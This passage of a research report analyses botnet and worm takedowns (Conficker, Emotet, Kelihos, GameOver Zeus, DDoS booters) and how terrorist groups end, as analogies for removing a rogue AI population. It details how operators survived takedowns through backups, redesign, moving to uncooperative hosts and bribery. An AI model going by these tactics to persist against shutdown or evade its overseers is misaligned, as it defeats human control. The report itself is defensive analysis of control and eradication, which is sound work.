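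The longer list also made it harder for the authors to reach infected machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that the defenders missed would have let the authors reach about 1% of the machines that day. They would have needed about 100 unblocked names to reach 63% in a day. Machines with the older versions tried all 250 names on their list, so the authors could reach any that were online through one missed name. Many members of the Working Group considered those versions more important to contain, and some suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust them while the authors relied on the direct links between machines.

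On 7 April the worm's authors used those links to send version E to machines that already had C. E installed a program for sending spam and another that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. It removed itself on 3 May and left C behind, which suggests that the authors had rented the machines out for a month. The Rendon Group calls E the authors' last known act.

### Why the worm stopped changing

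The Working Group went on blocking domain names, and nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed considered this part of the work a success. The worm's authors did lose contact with the millions of machines that had only A or B. But the blocking did not close the direct links between machines that had C, and the authors had just shown they could use those links. They could have kept changing the worm on those machines but chose not to.

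Their reasons are unknown. The publicity may have frightened them, or they may have been waiting for another customer. The Rendon Group concluded that the defenders had probably made it harder for the author to act with impunity, but also that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Conficker is therefore weak evidence that defenders can outlast a determined author. Piscitello thought that blocking names did not scale, because the authors could lengthen the list and spread it over more countries far more easily than the defenders could get those countries to help.

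Version C was the best defended but declined fastest. The number of internet addresses showing C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, while the numbers for A and B levelled off in the millions. The Rendon Group lists no way for C to infect a machine that did not already have an earlier version, although Piscitello lists several. If the Rendon Group is right, C could not replace the machines it lost, whereas A and B replaced many of theirs. In that case, the worm's authors had improved their control over the machines they held at the expense of gaining new ones.

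The signature check, one of the authors' precautions, kept working after they abandoned the worm. Millions of infected machines were contacting the Working Group's sinkholes, but the check kept the group from sending them a file that would remove the worm. Precautions built into a program may still protect it after its authors have left, even though it cannot make new plans.

### Six years of clean-up

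With its authors gone, the worm could decline only as owners cleaned or replaced their machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the worm to measure how fast people clean up an infection when nobody is working against them. They analysed 62 countries using the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period.

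A sinkhole records internet addresses, and one machine can have many. A typical German customer received a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one might keep the same address for months, so a week of records could show one German machine as seven. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the different addresses that appeared in each hour and averaged the counts. This misses machines that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison between countries. They then divided each country's average by its number of broadband subscribers, removed readings distorted by sinkhole failures, and left out India and Malaysia, where the counts were too unreliable.

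Infections followed a similar course across the countries, growing quickly, levelling off and then declining by a roughly constant percentage. Most countries peaked around the end of 2010, although the patch had been available for two years and the sinkhole had been running for almost as long. Cutting off the worm's authors had not stopped it from copying itself, and it peaked when it ran out of vulnerable machines.

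After the peak, the number of infections in week *t* was close to

*H* × e^(−*γt*),

where *H* is the number at the peak and *γ* is the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a *γ* of 0.009, which means that it lost 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, of its infections each year. Slow countries lost 23% a year and the fastest more than half. These are net figures, after new infections. At the median rate an infected population halves in about a year and a half, and a million machines would take nearly 30 years to fall below one.

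Several governments and internet providers had set up centres to speed this up by collecting records of infected machines, passing them to the providers and helping customers remove the programs. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with a national programme, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, with countries without one. They found no visible difference in growth, peak or decline, and the difference in decline rates was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.54). With so few programmes to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

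Most of the infected machines were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, which the centres worked with, so the centres were targeting the right networks. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent the Conficker data to providers. The providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that warned their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

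National conditions explained much more about the peak level of infection, which ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to over 1%. After Asghari and colleagues allowed for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows, a country's general level of computing development and its software piracy rate accounted for 78% of the remaining variation. Countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, other things being equal, probably because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. The rate of decline was harder to explain. It was only weakly related to how fast people replaced old versions of Windows, and in many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than those versions did. The owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average even to buy new computers.

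Later counts use different methods. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* gives the Working Group's figure as over 600,000 addresses. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security firm Trend Micro tallied more than 2.5 million infections during 2017, but a year's total is not comparable with a count of machines infected at one time. In 2019 the journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about the worm, put the number of infected computers at about 500,000. If the million machines of 2014 had declined by 37% a year, only about 110,000 would have been left by then. The decline may have slowed because most of the remaining machines were neglected, but the estimates are too rough to be sure.

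### Why a fixed target survived

In 2010 the worm was still on millions of machines, and the total was hardly changing despite free removal tools and an unprecedented international effort. Its authors had released nothing for more than a year. The worm persisted because the repair worked only where people installed it, and because cleaned machines could catch it again from a USB drive or a neighbouring computer. Removal can therefore fail even without a strategic adversary, so an infection that survives heavy removal efforts is not evidence of one.

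The defenders did not meet the island campaigns' requirement of putting every target within reach of something that would remove it. Their method worked on any one machine, but millions of owners had to agree to use it, whereas a helicopter pilot can drop bait on an island without needing such consent. Jose Nazario, who led the Working Group's clean-up effort, said in Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group* that members had considered mailing out millions of CDs that combined a removal program with songs and game demos, but they rejected the idea.

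Cutting off the authors still greatly reduced the threat from Conficker. Researchers had feared that someone could use the worm to attack essential parts of the internet, but afterwards it mostly caused local trouble. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* describes a law firm whose internet telephones worked badly because infected Windows XP machines on the same network kept trying to infect others. Infected machines were also vulnerable to other malware, since Conficker disabled their antivirus protection and security updates. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The share was 6% when they compared the records day by day, which reduces the error from changing addresses.

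### WannaCry and PlugX

Other worms had weaknesses that defenders could use without every owner's help. WannaCry spread through another Windows flaw on 12 May 2017, encrypted files and demanded payment to restore them. It reached more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact the same unregistered domain name and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the name that afternoon for about $11 to study the worm's traffic, and found out only later that he had stopped most of the spread.

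WannaCry's creators, whom the US and British governments later identified as North Korean, could not correct the copies that were already circulating. A new version would have had to spread from scratch while owners were rushing to install Microsoft's patch. Other people did release altered copies within days. One checked a different domain, which another researcher registered, and another skipped the check. Attackers with a botnet also tried to knock Hutchins's domain offline, which could have let the worm resume spreading.

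In 2019 the security firm Sophos reported that nearly all the WannaCry copies it was still detecting had been altered to bypass the check. Their encryption component was also damaged, so they spread without locking files. This resembles the spread of poison resistance in rats, because the registered domain stopped the original copies and left the remaining machines to the few that could ignore it. After someone altered the first such copy, its descendants could spread without anyone managing them.

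PlugX was easier to remove. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have used this program for years to control other people's computers, and one version copied itself onto USB drives. That version contacted a single IP address, and its operators abandoned the server there. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia obtained the address for $7 and set up a sinkhole there. Over six months, machines at about 2.5 million IP addresses contacted it, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day.

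Unlike Conficker, PlugX accepted unsigned commands, including one to delete itself. Sekoia could in principle have sent that command to every machine that contacted it. But deleting a program from a stranger's computer is illegal in many countries, so the firm left the decision to national authorities. France began removals in July 2024. The FBI, acting under court warrants, had deleted PlugX from 4,258 computers in the United States by January 2025. Owners did not have to install anything. However, the command could not reach computers that were offline, and it could not clean infected USB drives that were not plugged in.

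### When someone else takes over

The same lack of a signature check would have let a criminal who paid the $7 run any program on those machines. This kind of takeover has happened to another abandoned infection. Police in several countries took down the Andromeda botnet in 2017, and some of the domain names its programs contacted later expired. In January 2023 the security firm Mandiant reported that a group it suspected to be Turla, a Russian espionage team, had registered at least three of the expired names, which old Andromeda infections were still contacting. The group examined the machines that made contact and installed its own spying tools on selected ones in Ukraine.

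These hackers did not have to write or spread a worm, because paying to register a domain name gave them control of an existing infection. It had gone years without an operator and now had a capable one. Conficker's signature check makes it harder to take over. Several people interviewed by the Rendon Group thought a government could do it, but no such takeover has come to light. Asghari and colleagues recommended long-term funding for sinkholes so that clean-up could continue. The Andromeda case is another reason for that funding, because if defenders let a domain name expire, whoever registers it next may gain control of the remaining infected machines.

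## Botnets whose operators rebuild after a takedown

Conficker's creators abandoned their worm, so defenders had only the program to deal with. The people who run criminal botnets usually stay, because they earn their living from them. Police removed the Emotet botnet about as thoroughly as anyone has removed one, but its operators had started another within ten months.

### Emotet, 2021 to 2023

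Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank passwords. Its operators spread it by sending out huge numbers of emails with infected attachments, and later began charging other criminals to install programs on the infected computers. Their customers included ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, and the operators of TrickBot, another botnet. The US Department of Justice estimated that Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

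In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of the Emotet botnet's servers in a coordinated action. Ukrainian police reportedly arrested two people suspected of maintaining the servers. The infected machines accepted updates from these servers, so the police used the servers to send their own update. It made each machine contact only police servers and then delete Emotet on 25 April. This removed Emotet from all the infected machines except those that never received the update.

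In November the security researcher Luca Ebach noticed that TrickBot was installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) quotes Cryptolaemus, a research group that had helped the police, as saying that Emotet's operators were using TrickBot to gain a foothold before sending any spam. The new network did not yet seem very large.

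By the definition used in this report, the April uninstall came close to an eradication, and Emotet's return in November was a reintroduction. Rats usually return to a cleared island because someone was careless with a boat, whereas Emotet returned because people who knew how to build and run it decided to start again, and TrickBot's operators had infected machines to lend them. TrickBot had survived Microsoft's attempt to shut it down in October 2020. If that attempt had succeeded, Emotet's operators would have needed another way to restart.

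The operators never regained their old position. Black Lotus Labs, a research group at the telecoms company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 infected machines by March 2022, less than a tenth of the earlier total. The operators stopped sending spam in July 2022, resumed for less than two weeks in November, and returned for a few weeks in the spring of 2023. In 2024, police were still asking the public for information about the alleged leader, known as "Odd".

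The takedown is only one possible reason for this decline. Emotet had relied on macros, small programs inside documents, to infect computers, and in 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet. Emotet's operators tried other kinds of attachment with less success. They had also taken long breaks before the police acted, including one of about five months in 2020, so it is hard to tell whether the takedown caused the later ones.

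### Ten takedowns

Nobody keeps a complete register of botnet takedowns, and famous botnets that return get more coverage than those that do not. The ten cases below include botnets that returned and botnets that did not, but they are too few and too far from a random sample to show how often botnets return.

| Botnet and date | What defenders took | Arrests at the time | Time to return | Size after return |
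|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock, March 2011 | Servers at five hosting companies | None | Did not return | |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Domain names and the links between machines | None | About four months | Over 100,000 machines, up from about 41,000 |
| GameOver Zeus, June 2014 | Domain names and the links between machines | None (leader charged) | About five weeks | Thousands of machines, down from at least 500,000 |
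| Necurs, March 2020 | Six million domain names it would have used later | None | Did not return | |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | 120 of 128 servers | None | Days | About 140,000 new infections in 15 months |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Several hundred servers, then the infected machines | Two reported | Ten months | About 130,000 machines, down from 1.6 million |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | 52 servers and the infected machines | None | Under four months | Small campaigns, after 700,000 infections |
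| Pikabot, May 2024 | Part of a haul of over 100 servers | Four across the operation | Largely disappeared | |
| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | About 2,300 domain names | None | Weeks | Near its old level by July |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | Command servers | None (16 people charged) | About six months | Unclear |

The Rustock takedown is the most favorable example for defenders. According to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*, the botnet at one point sent nearly half of the world's spam. US marshals seized its servers in seven cities while Microsoft blocked the addresses that controlled it, and the botnet never came back.

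The Necurs takedown is limited evidence that blocking a botnet's domains keeps its operators from returning, because they may not have been planning to return. Microsoft worked out the six million domain names that the malware would generate over the next 25 months and arranged for registries to block them. But the security firm BitSight, which took part in the takedown, had seen the command servers go inactive a year earlier, leaving about two million infected machines without instructions.

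Losing the botnet did not necessarily put its operators out of business either. The FBI used Qakbot's servers to remove it from victims' computers, much as European police had done with Emotet. In December 2023 Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot in a small email campaign against hotels. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2025, Qakbot's alleged leader and his associates had meanwhile switched to getting into companies without a botnet, by flooding employees' inboxes with junk mail and then posing as the IT staff who could stop it.

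The operators of a botnet listed as "stayed down" in the table may therefore still be at work under another name. For the same reason, the size of a revived botnet can understate how far its operators have recovered.

### Operation Endgame and the actions of 2026

Many of the recent entries come from Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in May 2024. It targets programs criminals use to get into a network before deploying ransomware. Investigators took more than 100 servers in the first wave. A year later, according to Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně*, they took about 300 servers and 650 domain names and obtained 20 international arrest warrants. In another wave, in November 2025, they took 1,025 servers.

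In June 2026 the campaign turned to three programs that often worked in sequence. SocGholish showed visitors to hacked websites a fake browser update, Amadey installed further programs, and StealC stole passwords. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) reports that police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domain names and froze over €41 million in cryptocurrency. Microsoft used AI to help establish that Amadey and StealC shared infrastructure, although separate groups had developed them. Its lawyers could therefore treat them as one conspiracy. Researchers at Proofpoint and IBM found a flaw in StealC's control panel that the defenders exploited. Centrum.cz notes that the authorities announced no arrests.

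Five months later, police seized another 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). The operators may have rented these servers since June, or the police may have missed them the first time. Either way, StealC still had a substantial network before the second seizure. In the same action, police seized 120 servers from CastleRAT, a program known only since 2025 that lets its operators control other people's computers.

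The number of servers seized is a poor measure of progress, just as a count of dead rats does not show how many are left. More seizures can mean that police have become better at finding servers or that criminals are running more of them. The number of victims is more useful. Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in two weeks of May 2026 and cut off criminal control of over 18,000. These figures count different things, so their ratio is not a removal rate, but they suggest that many infected machines were out of reach.

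It will take longer to tell whether the Sality botnet will return. Its infected machines, up to a million at its peak, passed orders directly to each other, so there was no central server to seize. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that US authorities led an operation on 31 August 2026 that redirected the machines' traffic to a sinkhole and made the operator's command channel unusable. Europol had been helping to find and remove parts of the botnet since 2017. A few months without activity would not show that Sality is gone for good, since Emotet returned after ten months.

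### Repairing the network

Operators who intend to continue can repair the old network, redesign it so that the same takedown will not work again, or move to another host, country or name. Defenders can defeat repairs by working faster than the operators. After a redesign, the old method's success rate no longer predicts whether the next attempt will work. Moving reduces the share of the network that defenders can reach.

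TrickBot's operators responded to a takedown by trying to repair the botnet. In October 2020 Microsoft identified 69 servers essential to the botnet and disabled 62 of them, using a US court order and help from hosting companies abroad. The operators tried to add 59 more within days, and Microsoft disabled 58 of these. By 18 October Microsoft had disabled 94% of all the servers it had found.

By the arithmetic given earlier, Microsoft was winning. Adding 59 servers to 69 is 86% growth, which defenders can outpace by removing more than 46% of the total in the same period. But the defenders had to keep removing servers, and Microsoft had timed the action to protect the US election on 3 November. The infected machines still carried the program. Between that November and February 2022, the security firm Check Point counted about 140,000 newly infected machines. The operators then closed TrickBot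 themselves, by which time they had better tools.

Lumma's operators were just as quick. On 19 May 2025, the US government seized two of the domain names that customers used to log in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those the day after. By July, according to the security firm Trend Micro, Lumma was again attacking about as many accounts as before.

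Operators can sometimes repair a botnet without technical skill. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues report in *Beheading Hydras* that the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, got their seized domain names back by bribing a company that registered them.

### Redesign and the value of a backup

In 2013 Nadji and colleagues built a system called rza to find out what infected machines would do if they lost their operator. It runs a botnet's program on a test machine and simulates a takedown, either by telling the program that its domain names do not exist or by cutting its connections. Each simulation runs once for a set time and once for twice as long. A program with a fixed list of spare addresses will try the same number in both runs. A program that tries more in the longer run is generating new domain names or looking for other infected machines.

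They applied the system to 45 botnets that were active in April 2013.

| Backup if the main servers fail | Botnets |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| A fixed list of extra domain names | 17 |
| New domain names generated by a formula | 2 |
| Direct links between infected machines | 1 |

Nadji and colleagues concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 botnets by taking domain names alone. For the other three, they would also have to work out the formula or break into the links between machines, because otherwise the backup would restore the operator's control.

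The figure of 42 is a forecast about the programs as they stood that month. Nobody carried out those takedowns, and testing a program cannot show what its operator would do after one. The result does show that a target able to plan ahead does not always do so, since more than half of the operators had not prepared for a takedown at all. Perhaps they were careless, or perhaps they thought a takedown unlikely and a new botnet cheap.

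The same study examined three past takedowns, comparing how often computers looked up the domain names that defenders took over with how often they looked up related ones. In 2012 Microsoft took control of 3322.org, a Chinese service that the Nitol botnet used. Related domains with known links to malware received about 14 times as many lookups as those that Microsoft had redirected, so the takedown had missed most of the traffic. By this measure the Kelihos takedown of 2011 was nearly complete, but that botnet soon returned, larger than before.

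Nadji and colleagues found that Kelihos's program included direct links between machines, and suggested that this backup might have helped the botnet recover. Microsoft, however, said at the time that the original machines remained cut off and that someone had built a new botnet with slightly changed code. If Microsoft was right, a more complete takedown would not have helped, because the defenders had already isolated the old population.

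In *Still Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Perdisci and Antonakakis (2017) added the number of infected machines to their earlier estimate of the risks of a takedown and examined two more cases. Antonakakis had already said, in the announcement of the 2014 USENIX conference session *Revisiting Takedowns*, that only a handful of takedowns were an operational success.

The clearest example of a redesign followed the takedown of GameOver Zeus in June 2014. Its infected machines had passed orders to each other, and defenders broke into those links to isolate the machines. A new version appeared in July that replaced the links with a formula for generating domain names, so the defenders could not repeat their method. But it had to infect machines from scratch and never came close to the original's size. Conficker's developers had made a similar trade-off when they improved their control of existing machines.

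Emotet's operators gave the November 2021 version new encryption but kept most of the design that had let police send an uninstall command. Infected machines still received commands from a list of servers whose addresses were stored in the program.

### Moving to another host, country or name

In 2008 internet companies disconnected McColo, a US hosting firm that housed the servers of several botnets. Nadji and colleagues report that spam fell by two-thirds or more and later returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosts.

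Operators can hurt defenders' chances for longer by moving to a less cooperative country. Trend Micro found that after the 2025 takedown, Lumma's operators relied less on Cloudflare, an American company whose services can conceal where a website is hosted, and more on Selectel, a Russian hosting company. A US court can order Cloudflare, but not Selectel, to help.

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tracked how three malware operations changed their servers after takedowns in late 2015. It used download records from 12 million Symantec customers, taken on one day a week for a year. The three operations behaved quite differently.

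Dridex, which stole bank passwords, used more and more servers while police were redirecting its traffic to a sinkhole. It also used more servers in the United States, which was leading the action against it. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been retaliating or making up for losses. The sinkhole may also have affected the command servers but not the separate servers from which victims downloaded the program.

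Dorkbot's main download server moved from Germany to Poland, France, the Netherlands and back to France. The moves had begun before the takedown, so although they look like evasion, the police may not have caused them.

Upatre was a program that installed other malware, chiefly one called Dyre. Its activity fell sharply after Russian police raided the Dyre gang in November 2015. In April 2016 it switched from email services to a file-sharing site and domain names probably generated by an algorithm. That could be a redesign in response to the raid, although it came five months later.

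An operator can also continue the same business under a new name. Europol links SocGholish to Evil Corp, a Russian group that it also holds responsible for Zeus and Dridex, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026). If this is correct, police acted against the same group in 2015 and in 2026. Evil Corp had a reason to change names after the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2019, because American victims then risked penalties if they paid it a ransom. The group went on to release ransomware under a series of new names.

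When criminals sell a program as a kit, others can keep using it after one botnet's operator is arrested. In 2010, Dutch police seized 143 servers of the Bredolab botnet and the man who ran it was arrested, but researchers kept finding new samples of the malware. eWeek pointed out that other buyers of the kit could set up their own networks.

### Two waves against DDoS-for-hire services

The most detailed measurements come from "booters", services that carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for hire. In a DDoS attack, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Anyone can order one from a booter for a few dollars, and many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Booters do not infect their customers, and many do not use a botnet, but they are a good test of what operators do after a takedown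 because there are many of them and each has a public website that researchers can watch.

The FBI, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) and the Dutch police seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters in December 2022, and 13 belonging to 11 booters the following May. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both waves with help from the police. The researchers hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw, checked about 200 booters every Monday, and analysed four separate attack datasets.

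| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain name to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Old domain names registered in the US | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

Selection, the process that left resistant rats on farms that used warfarin, can largely explain the rise from 52% to 100%. Nine of the 11 booters in the second wave had already returned from the first. The operators most willing to give up had gone by then, so nearly all the second group would have come back even if nobody had learned anything. Vu and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that takedowns drive out only the less committed. Some operators probably had also learned how to survive, since they reopened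 faster once they had a new domain name and relied less on American companies. However, Vu and colleagues warn that the numbers are too small for reliable statistical tests of the return times.

The new sites in the first wave together attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had before they were seized, even though most had nearly the same name. Customers had to find the new address, usually through the booter's channel on the messaging app Telegram, and many did not.

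Attacks nevertheless returned to their previous level within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which by their own figures carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both waves, and new small booters opened. Part of the temporary fall may also have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured drop as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

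The FBI's earlier seizure of 15 booter sites, in December 2018, had a similar result. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, examined five months of internet traffic around the seizure and found only a temporary reduction. Most spam botnet takedowns also had little effect on spam after six weeks, according to a 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues that Ife and colleagues cite, although the effects lasted longest when a takedown included physical seizures.

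### The case for repeated disruption

Defenders know that the gangs come back, but argue that operators lose time, money and customers with each takedown, so repeated takedowns shrink the trade even if none of them ends it. Vu and colleagues make this case in *Taking Down Booters*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. They are arguing for what this report calls suppression. They do not expect to eliminate booters, but would count it as a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals.

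Some of the evidence supports takedowns. Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first wave never reopened. One operator called his illegal income "risky and unsustainable" the day after the seizures, and another offered his source code for sale. Users of the hacking forum that the researchers followed were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. The larger botnets Emotet, GameOver Zeus and Qakbot all came back much smaller.

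Cheaper measures can also suppress demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks elsewhere increased, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. Police have since expanded this approach, sending warnings to more than 75,000 suspected customers in April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). They also took down 53 domain names, slightly more than in the first wave of 2022, so they were still finding many domains to seize after more than three years of pressure.

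It is harder to show that cybercrime as a whole has shrunk. ITPro's *Botnets live long and prosper, despite cyber security efforts* reports that the average number of victims per command server fell from 3,763 in January 2015 to 338 in March, just after Europol took down Ramnit, a botnet of 3.2 million computers. The takedown could explain the drop, but the average would also fall if criminals spread the same victims over more servers. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell by about 35% in 2024, when police disrupted LockBit, then the largest ransomware gang. But more victims were also refusing to pay, partly because they had better backups, and nobody has separated the two causes.

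The main problem for the defenders' argument is that customers move elsewhere. When the FBI removed Qakbot, other criminals switched to Pikabot and DarkGate. Lumma declined in the autumn of 2025, after someone, probably a rival, published personal details of its alleged operators. Many of its customers then moved to StealC, which became a target of Operation Endgame the next year. One botnet can therefore shrink without reducing the total number of victims.

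The defenders' reply is strongest for the particular service they attack and for short periods when attacks do most harm, such as school holidays. It is weaker for attacks overall, which recovered within weeks in the best-measured case. It also assumes that operators want money and have other ways to earn it. Each disruption persuades some of them to leave, and those who remain are the hardest to deter.

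## What has stopped human operators, and what would carry over to an AI

Many people who fight botnets think the networks return because nobody catches the operators. In *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* (Lemos, 2013), Brian Foster, then chief technology officer of the security firm Damballa, said criminals had rebuilt nearly every botnet. He blamed poor cooperation among defenders, too little study of the programs, and the failure to arrest and prosecute the operators. If it takes arrests to end a botnet, the outlook for removing a rogue AI population is worse, because police cannot jail it.

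### Two arrests and a fugitive

Peter Levashov, a Russian who sold spam services on criminal forums, ran botnets from the late 1990s until 2017. They included Storm, Waledac and Kelihos, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Peter Levashov*. Researchers neutralised Waledac in 2010, and Kelihos appeared three months later. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped attack Kelihos, describes what followed in *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*.

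Machines infected with Kelihos found each other by exchanging lists of addresses, and each machine added what it received to its own list. Researchers took over the botnet four times by posing as infected machines and handing out lists that led to a sinkhole. The program's author added encryption and a blacklist of suspicious addresses but never fixed the underlying weakness. Levashov could manage without the fix because he paid other criminals for each computer they infected, and he rebuilt the network this way after every takeover except the last.

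He also became faster at returning. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who carried out the 2013 takeover, described the earlier returns in a Threatpost article that Vulners (2013) reposted. The second version appeared within three weeks of the September 2011 takedown. (The four months given earlier are probably the time until researchers reported it.) The third was running 20 minutes after defenders took over the second in early 2012, so someone must have prepared it beforehand. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) puts the gap at less than a day and notes that security firms disagreed about whether the old botnet had simply escaped the takeover.

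The last version of Kelihos ran from the summer of 2013 until April 2017, when Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona and US authorities took over the network. It did not return after that. The final takedown was unusually thorough. Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017) reports that defenders captured all the links between machines, redirected the backup domain names, and seized or disrupted the servers behind them. Court orders also allowed them to block any commands Levashov sent to regain control, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*. But the arrest is the more likely reason that Kelihos did not return, because Levashov could have bought new infections again if he had been free.

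CrowdStrike thinks someone else wrote the program. If so, the arrest removed the man who ran the business, and nobody who understood the code restarted it. His customers could buy spam services elsewhere. A rival advertised his own three days after the arrest, and another botnet sent large amounts of the kinds of spam that Kelihos had specialised in.

The operators of Mariposa, which stole passwords and bank details, also fought to keep their network. The *Mariposa Botnet Briefing* (2010), by Defence Intelligence, the Canadian security firm that discovered the botnet, reports that defenders began taking over its domain names in the autumn of 2009 and took the last of them on 23 December. On 22 January the chief operator bribed a junior employee of a European domain registrar, which was working with the defenders, to restore his control. The registrar dismissed the employee three days later,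 and the defenders regained the botnet.

Meanwhile, the operator, who called himself Netkairo, had used Mariposa to flood Defence Intelligence with traffic. According to the Spanish antivirus firm Panda Security, the attack cut off several Canadian universities and government institutions for hours. But in his hurry to recover the botnet, he had once connected directly from his home computer instead of through the service he normally used to hide his address. Spanish police arrested him on 3 February 2010, and the equipment they seized led them to two more men, whom they arrested three weeks later.

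The gang never recovered Mariposa. Netkairo and one of the others admitted running it but said they had not written the program (Krebs on Security, 2010). Both asked Panda for jobs. ITPro's *Fear and loathing in the Mariposa aftermath* describes how one of the operators later boasted on his blog about another botnet scheme. The arrests took the botnet away from these men but may not have changed anyone's mind about crime.

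The US Department of Justice estimated that the GameOver Zeus botnet had cost American victims more than $100 million. According to Nautilus, the FBI could not arrest its alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, while he stayed in Russia, so it set out to cut him off from the infected machines. In February 2015, eight months after the takedown, the department believed he was still in Russia. The United States offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but no arrest has come to light. Even so, the new version of GameOver Zeus that appeared after the takedown stayed small.

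Bogachev's case shows that a botnet can be crippled while its alleged leader is free. Rustock and Necurs did not return either, although police arrested nobody at the time. Emotet did return, after two arrests that left its alleged leader free. An arrest is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a botnet. It seems to help most when it removes the person who decides whether to rebuild and can pay for it.

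A somewhat larger collection of cases does not settle the matter. In *Botnet Takedown Initiatives*, Shirazi (2015) collected 19 takedowns and tentatively observed that most of the successful ones had a significant legal component. Kelihos was one of four successful takedowns without one. But a legal component can be a court order to seize servers, with no arrest. Shirazi also counted Kelihos as a success while its last version was still sending spam.

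### How terrorist groups ended

Terrorist groups provide a much larger sample of people who plan, hide and rebuild. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) studied 648 groups from a database of terrorist incidents, all of which existed between 1968 and 2006. They dated a group's end to the earliest evidence that it no longer existed or had stopped using terrorism. They judged the main reason for each ending, tested whether factors such as size and ideology made a difference, and examined a few groups in detail.

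A summary of RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008) counts 268 groups that ended, 136 that splintered and 244 that were still active. Jones and Libicki calculated their shares from the 268, leaving out the splintered groups because their members had continued using terrorism in other groups. The right-hand column below includes the splintered groups.

| What happened | Share of the 268 groups that ended | Share of 404, with splintered groups |
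|---|---|---|
| Politics: the group turned to non-violent means | 43% | 29% |
| Policing: police or intelligence agencies broke it up | 40% | 27% |
| Victory | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 7% | 5% |
| Splintering | Left out | 34% |

(Rounding takes the right-hand column past 100%.)

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison for botnets, whose operators often carry on under another name. By that count, policing ended about a quarter of the groups that disappeared, and in a third of them the organisation ended but its members carried on.

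Jones and Libicki found that governments were more likely to reach a settlement with a group when its goals were narrow. They also found that groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. They attribute the success of police to their permanent presence where members live, which helps them gather information and penetrate a group. For a rogue AI population, the nearest equivalent to the police might be the staff of hosting companies and data centres, who can notice unusual activity on their machines.

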